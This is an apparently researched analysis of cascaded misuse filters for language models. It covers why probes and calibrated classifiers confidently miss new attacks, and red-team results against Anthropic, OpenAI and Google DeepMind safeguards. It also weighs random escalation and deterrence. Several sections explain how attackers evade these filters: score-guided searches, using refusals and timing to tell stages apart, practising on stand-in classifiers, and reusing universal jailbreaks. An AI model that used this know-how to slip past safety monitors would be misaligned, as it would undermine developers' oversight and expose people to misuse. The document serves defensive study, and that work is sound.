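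Sometimes even the whole text of a request isn't enough to identify an attack. Many of the login bypasses among the recent web attacks looked like ordinary requests for a password reset or an access token. Whether such a request is legitimate depends on what has already happened in the application, which no classifier in the study could see. ModernBERT escalated 15% of the login bypasses, the rule set 11% and Jev 86%. Misuse filters that read only prompts similarly lack context.

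### Averaging hides a short harmful part

The mean-pooled linear probe in the first row of Google DeepMind's table scores every token and averages the scores over the whole prompt. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. Averaging alone can produce an increase like this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each harmless token gets a logit of −3 and each token of a harmful request gets +5. If a prompt has 100 tokens and half of them are harmful, the average is

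(50 × 5 − 50 × 3) / 100 = +1

which corresponds to a 73% probability of harm. If the same 50 harmful tokens sit in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is

(50 × 5 − 9,950 × 3) / 10,000 = −2.96

which corresponds to about 4.9%. A prompt with no harmful tokens at all would get −3, or 4.7%. The probe has scored every harmful token correctly, but the final score hardly differs from that of a harmless prompt. No usable escalation threshold fits between the two.

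In 2025 Cunningham and colleagues had already found that mean-token probes do worse on long inputs for this reason. They left the probe's training alone and changed only how it combines the scores. The revised probe takes a short moving average along the text and uses the highest value, so harmless text elsewhere no longer lowers the score. In Google DeepMind's tests, this change cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73%. The activations evidently contained the information the probe needed, but averaging had obscured it.

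Taking the highest value makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, because every token is another chance to cross the threshold. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, and tokens were independent, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the probe 59% of the time. In the tests, the moving-average probe flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A developer with a small benign budget would have to raise the threshold, and would then miss more attacks.

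An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but it still averages over the whole prompt, and it missed 87.88% of long attacks. Adding long prompts to its training data cut this to 1.34% but took 22 times the training compute. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Without training on long prompts, it missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts.

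Dilution is therefore the easiest of the four causes to fix. It may also explain one of the web results. The n-gram model has no fixed limit on input length, yet its escalation rate fell from 58% to 15% when attacks came late in long requests, and its false alarm rate fell from 5% to almost zero. Both rates would fall if the extra text diluted every score.

### Calibration can make a middling score look safe

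Calibration converts a classifier's raw scores into probabilities. Developers collect scores on labelled examples and fit a curve that gives the share of harmful cases at each score. The curve can be accurate for every attack used to fit it and still be badly wrong about a new one.

Take another invented case, in which harmless requests have an average score of 0 and known attacks an average of 6, each spread in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the two groups are equally common, the log-odds of harm at a score x are

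6x − 18

A new kind of attack scores 2. That is higher than about 98% of harmless requests, so the classifier has detected something unusual. But known attacks almost never score as low as 2, so the formula gives log-odds of −6, or a 0.25% probability of harm.

Now suppose the classifier is worse at recognising known attacks, so their scores average 4. The log-odds become 4x − 8, and the same score of 2 now means a 50% probability of an attack. A classifier that separates known attacks more cleanly from harmless traffic can therefore be more confidently wrong about an unfamiliar attack.

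Kisielewicz and colleagues found this pattern in the classifiers they trained. Many held-out attacks scored higher than most harmless requests but still fell in the range of scores that the calibration curve associated with harmless traffic. Two other ways of fitting the curve gave similar results wherever the curve stayed accurate for known attacks.

Calibration was not the only cause, however. Averaged over the three largest families, ModernBERT's uncalibrated probabilities were below 0.05 for 30% of held-out attacks, and calibration reduced this share to 21%. For the n-gram model, the share fell from 55% to 22%. After the same calibration, Jev gave only about 1% of held-out attacks probabilities that low. The calibration curve is harmful when training has already left new attacks with low or middling scores.

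A developer can avoid some of the damage by ignoring the probability and escalating the highest-scoring share of traffic. In the invented case, allowing 5% of benign traffic to be escalated puts the threshold at a score of 1.64, so the first stage would escalate the new attack despite its probability of 0.25%. In the study's three main ModernBERT runs, between 9% and 14% of held-out traversal attacks had probabilities below 0.05 but still ranked high enough for escalation.

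Statistical guarantees don't remove the problem. The researchers also used conformal prediction to create a rule that should pass no more than 5% of attacks on average. With ModernBERT, the rule passed 1.2% of attacks from known families but 65% of attacks from the held-out traversal family. The guarantee covers only attacks that resemble those used to set the threshold. Based on the traversal results, if a service received ten million requests a day, including 10,000 traversal attacks, ModernBERT would pass 6,509 of those attacks and Jev 248.

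### What happens when the weak classifier goes first

Jev would cost about $93,000 a year to run on ten million requests a day, so an operator might want a cheaper classifier in front of it. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried first stages that forwarded only their top-ranked 20% of traffic to Jev. They set Jev's threshold so that the two stages together still escalated about 5% of harmless requests for closer examination.

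| First stage in front of Jev | Held-out traversal escalated |
|---|---|
| None, Jev reads everything | 99% |
| Rule set | 97% |
| ModernBERT | 79% |
| N-gram model | 19% |

With the n-gram model as its first stage, the cascade lost four fifths of the attacks that Jev alone would have escalated. The gate was four times as loose as the 5% budget allowed, but that hardly helped, because the model could barely tell held-out traversal attacks from ordinary traffic. A random traversal attack scored higher than a random harmless request only 55% of the time. The recall bounds imply that a better second stage can't help in this case.

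With the rule set as its first stage, the cascade escalated at least 89% of the attacks in every held-out family. On the recent attacks it escalated 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone, and it escalated only 29% of the login bypasses. The rule set gave 80% of the login bypasses a score of zero, the same score it gave most harmless requests. Any threshold low enough to escalate those attacks would therefore escalate most harmless requests too. A first stage that does well on one collection of new attacks may miss a different kind of attack in the next.

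### What a fixed benign budget allows

The results so far are for a second stage that can examine 5% of harmless traffic. Many operators can examine much less. With a budget of 0.1%, Jev escalated between 82% and 97% of each held-out family, and Clef between 68% and 91%. One ModernBERT run escalated 81% of held-out traversal at a 5% budget, the best of the ten, but only 6% at 0.1%.

The same limit applies to the obvious remedy of combining signals. The researchers tried escalating a request if either of two models flagged it as suspicious. They tested three pairs of models on all seven families, and no pair escalated significantly more attacks than its better model alone. The two models shared one budget, so each needed a stricter threshold than it would have used alone. A pair could therefore do better only if the second model caught more additional attacks than the first one missed because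 of its stricter threshold.

Asking one model several versions of the same question and escalating when its answers disagreed did worse. On the three largest families, this rule helped Clef catch 8 more attacks but made it miss 79 that it otherwise caught. Another signal, how far a request lay from anything in ModernBERT's training data, helped only on held-out traversal, where it raised escalation from 81% to 87% within the same budget. It lowered escalation of Log4Shell from 96% to 92% and made little difference elsewhere.

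Attackers can also use up the second stage's capacity by sending harmless requests that contain patterns found in attacks. Every trained or commercial classifier escalated these requests more often than ordinary ones. Suppose the second stage can examine ten requests a second. If the first stage escalates 5% of ordinary requests, it takes 200 of them a second to reach that limit. With the attack-like requests, it would take 122 a second if Clef is the first stage, 99 with Jev and 30 with the n-gram model.

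Very long harmless requests were even more effective. Clef escalated 97% of them and Jev 43%, so about 10 a second would fill the second stage behind Clef and about 23 a second behind Jev. The n-gram model and the rule set escalated no more than 5%. Refusing all requests of that length would stop the flood, but would also block 7% of the distinct requests in the recorded browsing. An operator whose second stage is full has to delay traffic, pay for more capacity or raise the escalation threshold, which lets more attacks pass.

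### When an attacker can see the score

The attacks discussed so far were fixed in advance. An attacker who can query the first-stage classifier and read its probability can also search for a version of an attack that scores just low enough to avoid escalation. Kisielewicz and colleagues automated this search against several models. Of 99 held-out attacks that Jev had escalated, 19% got past it within 100 queries and 43% within 300.

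Many of these successes were luck. Jev doesn't always give the same answer to the same request, and the successful versions scored only just below the threshold. When the researchers resubmitted each version five times, Jev escalated 60% of the submissions. Only 18 of the 43 versions passed in most of the repeats, and 4 passed in all of them. Clef always gives the same answer to the same request, so the 26% of attacks that the search got past it within 150 queries all kept passing. A test that counts a single pass as a success would overstate the weakness of a classifier like Jev, although an attacker who can resubmit freely may need only one pass. The researchers left such resubmission out of the study's scope and noted that every escalated copy reaches the second stage.

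The benign budget also made a large difference here. A smaller budget means a higher threshold, so the search doesn't have to lower the score as much to get below it.

| Benign budget | Attacks that got past Jev | Attacks that got past Clef |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 26% |
| 1% | 71% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 97% |

The percentages count only attacks that the model had escalated at that budget before the search began. The search made up to 300 queries per attack against Jev and up to 150 against Clef.

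Two smaller models, Clef-flash and Qwen2.5-7B, did far worse. Every attack they had escalated eventually got past them, after a median of seven queries. Qwen2.5-7B could also be fooled without a search. Claims within a request that it was harmless cut the model's escalation of attacks from 88% to 23%, but barely affected Jev, Clef or the rule set. Evasions rarely carried over from one model to another. Only 5% of the requests that got past Jev also got past Clef, which gives an operator some reason to keep the first-stage classifier private.

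The search could see the probability, which most attackers on a misuse filter cannot, because the developer need not reveal it. But it had little time and a limited set of changes to try. Human red-teaming of complete misuse filters is better evidence of what determined people can do.

### How far the web results apply to misuse filters

The study measured whether the first stage escalated an attack, not whether a second stage would then have recognised it, so its figures are upper limits on what a whole cascade would catch. Only three families had more than 1,000 held-out attacks in the test data. Path traversal accounts for most of the trained classifiers' losses. The harmless traffic came mainly from one recording made with one browser.

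The good results for Jev and Clef are hard to interpret because either model may have seen the attack families before. The cleanest check used attacks on flaws published after each model's release. Jev escalated all nine, which is consistent with a true escalation rate as low as 66%, and Clef escalated four of five. But all of these attacks belonged to known classes.

Web requests also have a more rigid format than conversations, and many web attacks depend on characteristic strings that a classifier can memorise, whereas people can make a harmful request to a language model in ordinary prose. The trained classifiers in the study had at most 421 million parameters and read only text. The probes in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's filters use the activations of a much larger model, which may generalise better to unfamiliar attacks. Google DeepMind's selected probe missed only 2.41% of existing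 jailbreaks, none of which were in its training data, but it missed 42.46% of the red-teaming attacks. The web results show that a classifier can be nearly perfect on known attacks and confidently wrong about a large part of a new family, but given these differences, they don't predict how often a misuse probe will fail.

### A theorem about filters with less computing power

Better training, wider inputs and better ways of combining scores can reduce confident misses. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no external filter much faster than the guarded model can be made reliable.

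The theorem concerns filters that read prompts. The developer may query the guarded model freely while training the filter, but in use the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. The filter must accept nearly all harmless prompts, since otherwise it could reject everything. The theorem also requires that harmless prompts vary greatly.

The proof relies on cryptographic time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve, and using many computers at once doesn't shorten the wait. Cryptographers believe that these puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it. If they do, an attacker can hide a harmful instruction in a prompt so that a model with enough computing time can recover it, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues conclude that, for any source of varied harmless prompts, there is a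 model and a way to produce harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the harmless ones.

This implies that a cascade's low-compute prompt classifier would send such a prompt to the second stage no more often than an ordinary one, even if the second stage had enough computing power to recognise it. Making the first stage larger wouldn't help unless its computing time came close to the guarded model's.

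The theorem establishes that such models exist, but not that any deployed model is one. The researchers built their model for the proof, designing it to look for hidden instructions and carry them out. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography that first looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that today's language models behave like the one in the proof. None of the confident misses in the web study or in Google DeepMind's tests required such a construction.

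The theorem also doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary jailbreaks, or show how much less compute than the guarded model a practical filter can safely use. It doesn't cover two common designs. Linear probes are excluded because they use the guarded model's activations, and the theorem applies only to filters without access to them. Exchange classifiers are excluded because they also check the answer, which may be easy to recognise as harmful even when the prompt was not.

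The paper has a separate theorem about filters that read answers, including filters with more computing time than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is hidden by a puzzle that the filter can't solve in time. Ball and colleagues note that if harmful answers are easy to recognise, a filter for them is easy to build. Plain instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack are usually closer to that easy case, provided that the first stage reads the answer, not just the prompt.

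## What did red teams find when they attacked whole cascades?

Red-teamers found at least one serious attack on each of the four filters in Anthropic's published tests, including both cascades. These tests let people revise an attack after each failure, unlike the fixed collections of attacks discussed so far. But too few attacks succeeded to show whether putting a cheap classifier first weakened the filter, and Anthropic hasn't reported which stage each attack got past.

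### What an attack has to achieve

An attack has to meet three conditions at once. The filter must let the exchange through, the guarded model must answer instead of refusing, and the answer must be good enough to use. The chance of success is

P(filter lets it through) × P(model answers, given that) × P(answer is useful, given both)

An attack that is better at getting past filters can be worse at getting the model to comply. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked a model with one filter on its prompts and another on its answers. The attack that worked best against the whole system did worse than a simpler attack when they removed the filters. With the filters in place, the simpler attack never succeeded on their most clearly harmful requests.

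The filter is often the hardest part to defeat. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body whose red team tests developers' safeguards by attacking them. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that getting past a model's own refusals is much easier than getting past a separate classifier. That gap may be shrinking. On OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%.

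Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get past safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains why for cyberattacks, which take a model dozens to hundreds of turns. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and, in OpenAI's view, the attacker's effort rises exponentially. OpenAI argues similarly about biology, where it expects an attacker to need repeated help as problems come up.

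Whether an attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of steps depends on what happens after a failed attempt. According to an early figure from OpenAI, its safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts from red-teamers attempting six new tasks that stand in for novel biological threats. Suppose a project needs ten such prompts to get through, and each has an independent 6.5% chance. An attacker who must start again after any failure will almost never finish, but one who can retry each step separately needs about 154 attempts on average (10 divided by 0.065), so the effort rises only in proportion to the number of steps. With a universal jailbreak, little more than ten attempts might be enough.

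The safeguards would catch about 144 of those 154 attempts, which would give the developer good reason to ban the account. OpenAI's argument therefore relies on enforcement against users as well as on the filter's recall.

### What refusals and delays give away

How much an attacker can learn by trial and error depends on what the system reveals. McKenzie and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can inspect the classifiers or see only the verdicts, and by whether they can tell the components apart. In their main experiment, the attacker saw only verdicts but knew which component had blocked each request. This was realistic in 2025. They report that Claude Opus 4's API disclosed which component had blocked a request, and that an attacker could infer this for GPT-5 from indirect clues across successive requests.

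Someone attacking a cascade would also want to know whether an exchange was escalated. If the first stage can't block anything by itself, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's current designs, a refusal by the filter means that the first stage escalated the exchange. An answer could mean either that the first stage passed the exchange or that the second stage cleared it. If the second stage takes noticeable time to run, a delay could reveal which happened. In OpenAI's system, a pause in the middle of an answer could reveal that an activation classifier had reacted.

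These clues give an attacker much less information than the numerical scores available to the automated search in the web-security study. But they could still help an attacker work on fooling the first stage separately, instead of both classifiers at once.

### Attacks can make the guarded model less capable

An attack that hides a request from a filter may also make the task harder for the model it protects. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks on Anthropic's older filters, which judged prompts and answers separately. They tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% without an attack to 32.3% with the first and 49% with the second.

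GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The first attack left the model with about 15% of its normal advantage over guessing, and the second left it with about 49%. Someone using the first attack would do little better than guessing on hard science questions.

The difference between the two attacks matters more than their average. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that attackers could probably develop other attacks that preserve more of the model's ability. The test also measures general scientific reasoning through multiple-choice questions, and a model that does badly on them may still repeat dangerous facts it has memorized.

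The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the most important component is how much capability an attacker gains beyond what is already available elsewhere. The top score goes to jailbreaks under which the model performs cyberattacks about as well as it would without safeguards. The Forum is still taking comments on the draft and advises against relying on it yet.

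### Anthropic's red-teaming campaigns

Anthropic tested for all three conditions together. Participants were given access to a guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had to find one strategy that produced detailed answers to all eight. A language model graded each answer against a list of details based on what a model without safeguards would give. An answer succeeded if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's score. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. Anthropic offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

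| Filter | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older separate filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.032 |
| First two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.021 |
| Production cascade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

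The counts and queries come from Cunningham and colleagues, and the Poisson intervals are calculated from those figures. A Poisson interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the count, assuming that successful attacks occur independently at a steady rate. For example, if red-teamers find one vulnerability, the expected number from an identical campaign could be anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing both ends by 198 gives the range in the last row.

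We can't rank the last three filters from these data, because their intervals overlap almost completely. The production cascade has the lowest observed rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call its results the strongest of the four. But if it were as easy to break as the first cascade appeared to be, 198,000 queries would still turn up only 1.74 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time.

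There is somewhat better evidence that all three newer filters improved on the older ones. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. This supports Anthropic's decision to have classifiers read the prompt and answer together, which all three newer filters do, but it isn't evidence for the cascade design.

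The most relevant comparison for cascades is between the single exchange classifier and the first cascade, which guarded the same model. Red teams found vulnerabilities in the two systems at almost the same rate, a little under 0.009 per thousand queries. But they found only seven in total, so a 95% interval for the ratio of the rates runs from about one sixth to ten. The data are therefore consistent with the cascade being anywhere from about six times as hard to break as the single classifier to ten times as easy. The cascade's second-stage classifier was also a newer model, so even a clear difference wouldn't have isolated the effect of the first stage.

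### What else changed between the campaigns

The guarded models differed, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For both cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions. It gave red-teamers the earlier questions and grading lists to practise on, which improved the submissions. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers, and shifted money from partly successful attacks to universal ones. The practice material would tend to help attackers, while the smaller rewards for partial success may have discouraged some submissions of attacks that worked on six of the eight questions.

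Queries also vary in how much effort they take. The production campaign averaged about 114 queries an hour over an estimated 1,736 hours, so many were probably quick retries or came from scripts. One skilled person may also find several related attacks, which would make the true uncertainty wider than the Poisson intervals.

Anthropic counted queries only from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to leave out people using the free access for something else. That rule could also leave out a red-teamer whose attacks the filter almost never detected, which would make the query count too low and the calculated rate too high.

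The reported discovery times aren't directly comparable because they summarize different sets of attacks. Four attacks on the older filters each answered all eight questions, and red-teamers said they took 27 hours on average. One such attack on the single exchange classifier took 100 hours. The first cascade's five high-risk vulnerabilities took 33 hours on average. The production cascade's only vulnerability took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the longest minimum time of any system. But the minimum of thirteen discovery times will usually be lower than a single discovery time, even if both filters are equally hard to break.

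Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on either cascade that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. But according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The absence of a successful attack in a bounty programme therefore doesn't establish that stronger attackers would fail.

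The claim also depends on a strict reading of "universal". Elsewhere, the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The production cascade's one high-risk vulnerability worked on more than five of eight questions, so it seems to meet that looser definition.

The attack on the production cascade may have succeeded because the probe scored the exchange low enough to pass it, because the probe escalated the exchange but lowered the combined score below the blocking threshold, or because the second-stage classifier also misjudged it. Only the first is a gap created by the cascade, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell which occurred without the stage scores. A vulnerability may also involve no classifier error, since Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that bugs in the surrounding software could create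 effective jailbreaks.

### What outside testers found

UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, but doing so now takes longer. In December 2025, the technology news site UKTN (2025) wrote, citing the institute's trends report, that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase.

The institute's later tests of OpenAI's models covered whole safeguard systems. The Decoder reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. Citing OpenAI's system card, the security site Penligent reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch. Some took only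 hours, although the testers had extensive "grey-box" access, so they could see more of how the system worked than an ordinary user can.

According to the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6's monitor has the same two stages as Astra's. UK AISI's results therefore come from a system with a cascade, but the published accounts don't separate failures of the topical classifier from failures of the reasoning model.

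In July 2026, FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the STACK study, published a comparison of four models based on a weaker search for jailbreaks. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran 1,500 attacks against each model, using combinations of publicly documented techniques. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI calls its test a floor and doesn't claim that passing it makes a model secure. Safeguards that withstand a broad search of known attacks can still fail against experts who have better access and adapt to what they see.

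*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports UK AISI's most general result. An automated attack could produce universal jailbreaks for classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI when its only feedback was whether the classifier had flagged each attempt. Keeping a classifier's scores private is therefore not enough by itself, although it would have stopped the search in the web-security study.

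This is limited evidence of what an ordinary attacker could do. UK AISI says that the method took months to develop, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. It ran the attack against OpenAI from accounts that were exempt from bans. It also says the Anthropic system had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming. The production cascade was red-teamed for less than half as long, so the attack may have been on an earlier Anthropic filter.

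### What the red teams recommend

The STACK attack succeeded on 71% of clearly harmful requests when the attacker could see which component had refused, and on 33% when McKenzie and colleagues developed it against a stand-in system and then transferred it to the target. Their filters checked all traffic, with no first stage selecting which requests went to a better classifier. The result therefore shows that an attacker can defeat several filters in turn, but it doesn't measure the extra vulnerability that such a first stage adds.

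McKenzie and colleagues' first recommendation is to hide which component refused. For example, the guarded model could write every refusal, so that a block by the filter looks the same as a refusal by the model. In a cascade, this would also make escalations harder to recognise, because a refusal can also come from the model after the first stage has passed the exchange.

Their second recommendation is to remove timing clues by running all the remaining stages even after one has flagged a request. This adds little computation when few requests are flagged. Hiding escalation the same way would add much more, because the second stage would have to examine everything that the first stage passes. Anthropic's production cascade escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so its second stage would have about 18 times as much work. A developer could instead return every answer after the same delay, but this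 would make the service slower for everyone.

They also advise developers to restrict access to the filters and to closely related models, including access through public releases or separate moderation services. An attacker with a similar classifier can practise on it privately. Training a filter on private data or starting from an unpublished model should make it harder to imitate. OpenAI applies a related idea within its own system by training the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

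UK AISI mainly advises looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because improving a classifier that judges one exchange at a time may not stop an automated attack. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, in its version for the machine-learning conference ICML, bases this advice on the relatively large number of flags the attack sets off while it is being developed. UK AISI expects that these flags would probably get a standard account banned. It also advises against relying on any single point of failure, especially one that an attacker can test directly. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed measures against this attack. OpenAI also uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and says that for Astra it improved how its safeguards use such context.

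Monitoring of this kind works best while an attacker is still failing. A finished attack that the first stage scores as harmless raises no flags there, and an attacker who develops an attack on a stand-in system may need only a few attempts on the real one.

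## Does sending a random share of low-scoring traffic to the second stage help?

Once an attack reliably gets a low first-stage score, an attacker can reuse it without the second stage ever examining it. With random escalation, each exchange that scores below the escalation threshold still has a small probability ρ of going to the second stage. If it does, the system withholds the answer until the second stage has judged it. This can make repeated misuse risky, but it does little against someone who needs only one answer.

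A search found no direct tests of random escalation on misuse filters. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts jailbreak defences into six stages, from training to checks on finished answers, and random escalation is not among them. The case for it therefore comes from probability calculations and from research on inspections and airport searches.

### Detection and cost at different rates

Let q be the share of attacks evading the first stage that the second stage would catch if it examined them. The second stage examines each such attack with probability ρ, so it catches any one attempt with probability ρq. If attempts are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of n attempts is

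1 − (1 − ρq)ⁿ

If the first stage already escalates a share e of traffic based on scores, randomly escalating a share ρ of the rest adds ρ(1 − e). Anthropic's production probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so a ρ of 1% would escalate another 0.945% and increase the second stage's work by 17%. The table assumes that q is 0.9.

| ρ | Extra second-stage load | Caught on a single attempt | Caught at least once in 8 attempts | Caught at least once in 100 attempts |
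|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 0.9% | 7% | 60% |
| 5% | 86% | 4.5% | 31% | 99% |
| 10% | 172% | 9% | 53% | Over 99.9% |

Anthropic's red-teamers had to get answers to eight questions. If a random 1% of low-scoring traffic goes to the second stage (ρ = 1%), someone who already had a working universal jailbreak could ask all eight with a 93% chance of not being caught.

The extra load looks large because the production system uses so little compute to begin with. If the compute used by Anthropic's previous generation of filters is set at 100, the production system's would rise from 3.5 to about 4.1 with ρ at 1%, and to about 9.5 with ρ at 10%. Even 9.5 is only a third of what the first cascade used.

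A developer could use the same compute to lower the escalation threshold instead. In the earlier bell-curve model, the weak gate escalates 92% of harmful requests when nobody is attacking it. Lowering the threshold enough to escalate another 0.945% of harmless traffic raises that to 93%, while random escalation leaves it at 92%. If an attack lowers the scores of harmful requests by 4, so that they score lower than ordinary traffic, the gate escalates only 0.47% of them. The lower threshold raises this to 0.59%, and random escalation raises it to 1.46%. Random escalation is better against confident misses, although it still leaves nearly all of them unexamined.

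The system also has to make the random choice only once per exchange. Anthropic's filter rescores an exchange as the answer grows, and a new 1% chance of escalation at each of 20 rescorings would send 18% of exchanges to the second stage.

### Why q may be well below ordinary recall

The second stage's ordinary recall is an average over all harmful exchanges, but q covers only those that get past the first stage. If the two classifiers have similar weaknesses, these exchanges will be harder than average for the second stage too.

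Google DeepMind's results put q, the share of attacks missed by the probe that the second stage would catch, between 51% and 100% for red-teaming attacks. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. If the probe also missed every attack that Flash missed, Flash would miss 20.65/42.46, or 49%, of the attacks that got past the probe, and q would be 51%. If the two missed entirely different attacks, q would be 100%. On short attacks, each missed 8.58%, so q could be anything from 0 to 100%. Kramár and colleagues don't report how many attacks both missed, but a developer with both sets of verdicts could calculate q directly.

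The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can also make repeated use look riskier for an attacker than it is. A universal jailbreak uses one strategy many times, and the second stage may catch that strategy every time or never. Suppose it always catches 90% of strategies and never catches the other 10%. If ρ is 10%, the chance of catching an attacker at least once in 100 attempts is then 90%, whereas the formula gives over 99.9%. Once a developer introduces random escalation, attackers also have a reason to look for strategies that get past both stages, so q could fall.

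### What a detection achieves

If the system only refuses the exchanges it catches, an attacker with a ρq of 0.9% loses fewer than one answer in a hundred. Random escalation has a much larger effect if the developer also closes the account.

Suppose an attacker wants to make 100 requests that the guarded model would answer. With ρ at 1% and q at 0.9, an attacker with a single account gets 66 answers on average before the developer closes it, while one who uses a new account for every request gets 99. With ρ at 10%, the averages are 10 and 91. For a given ρ, both attackers have the same chance of being detected at least once, but when every request comes from a new account, each detection stops only one request.

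*Timely inspection and deterrence* gives the general condition for inspections to deter: the inspected party must expect to gain less by breaking the rules than by keeping them. Suppose an attacker gains g from each answer and loses L when caught. Another attempt is worthwhile as long as

(1 − ρq) × g > ρq × L

To deter the attacker, L must be at least 110 times g when ρ is 1%, and about 10 times g when ρ is 10%. Losing an account that is cheap to replace won't deter anyone who values the answer highly. The same paper covers cases where detection must happen within a critical time. For a single dangerous answer, that time ends when the answer is delivered. A later check can lead to action against the account, but it can't take the answer back.

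False alarms limit how harshly a developer can respond to a flag. Suppose one in 100,000 low-scoring exchanges is an attack, and the second stage wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. Random escalation would produce about 111 false flags for every real one, so closing accounts after a single flag would mostly punish innocent users.

A milder response is to send everything from a flagged account to the second stage for a while. Each further attempt by an attacker is then detected with probability q instead of ρq, while an innocent user may notice only some delay. The extra load is small because few accounts are flagged.

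### Random searches at airports

American airports faced a similar problem with the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), introduced in the late 1990s. CAPS scored passengers using data such as their ticket purchases, then selected those with the highest scores and a small random share of the rest for a closer search.

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued that CAPS was less secure than selecting passengers purely at random. Passengers could tell when CAPS had selected them, so a terrorist group could send members on harmless trips and then give the real mission to someone CAPS never selected.

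The paper compares two ways of searching 8% of passengers. One chooses all 8% at random, and the other searches the highest-scoring 6% and a random 2%. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a closer search catches an armed terrorist 75% of the time, and that the basic screening everyone else gets does so 25% of the time. Against a terrorist with a reliably low score, the chances of an arrest are

random searches: 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29%

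CAPS: 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 26%

The paper calls this a gap of four percentage points, but the difference between its numbers is three. Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated attacks with different distributions of scores. CAPS did worse than random searches when the group used a member who had made four trial trips without being selected.

The gap is small because most of the arrests in both cases come from basic screening. A misuse cascade whose first stage can only pass or escalate traffic has no equivalent of basic screening. Without basic screening, the same calculation gives 6% for random searches and 1.5% for CAPS.

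The airport example supports adding some random escalation to a score-based rule, as CAPS did with its random 2%, but it doesn't justify making all escalation random. If a filter escalated 5.5% of traffic at random and q were 0.9, it would catch only 5% of attacks, even of the crude ones that any reasonable probe would have escalated.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, thought that Chakrabarti and Strauss had overlooked deterrence. In their example, basic screening stops a lone terrorist 20% of the time and a closer search 85% of the time. The system has a 60% chance of rating him high-risk, and he attacks only if he expects at least a 25% chance of success. Without a trial trip, his chance of success is

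0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 41%

so he attacks. If he makes a trial trip first, there is a 60% chance that he learns he is rated high-risk and gives up. Otherwise he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. His overall chance of success falls to 0.40 × 0.80, or 32%.

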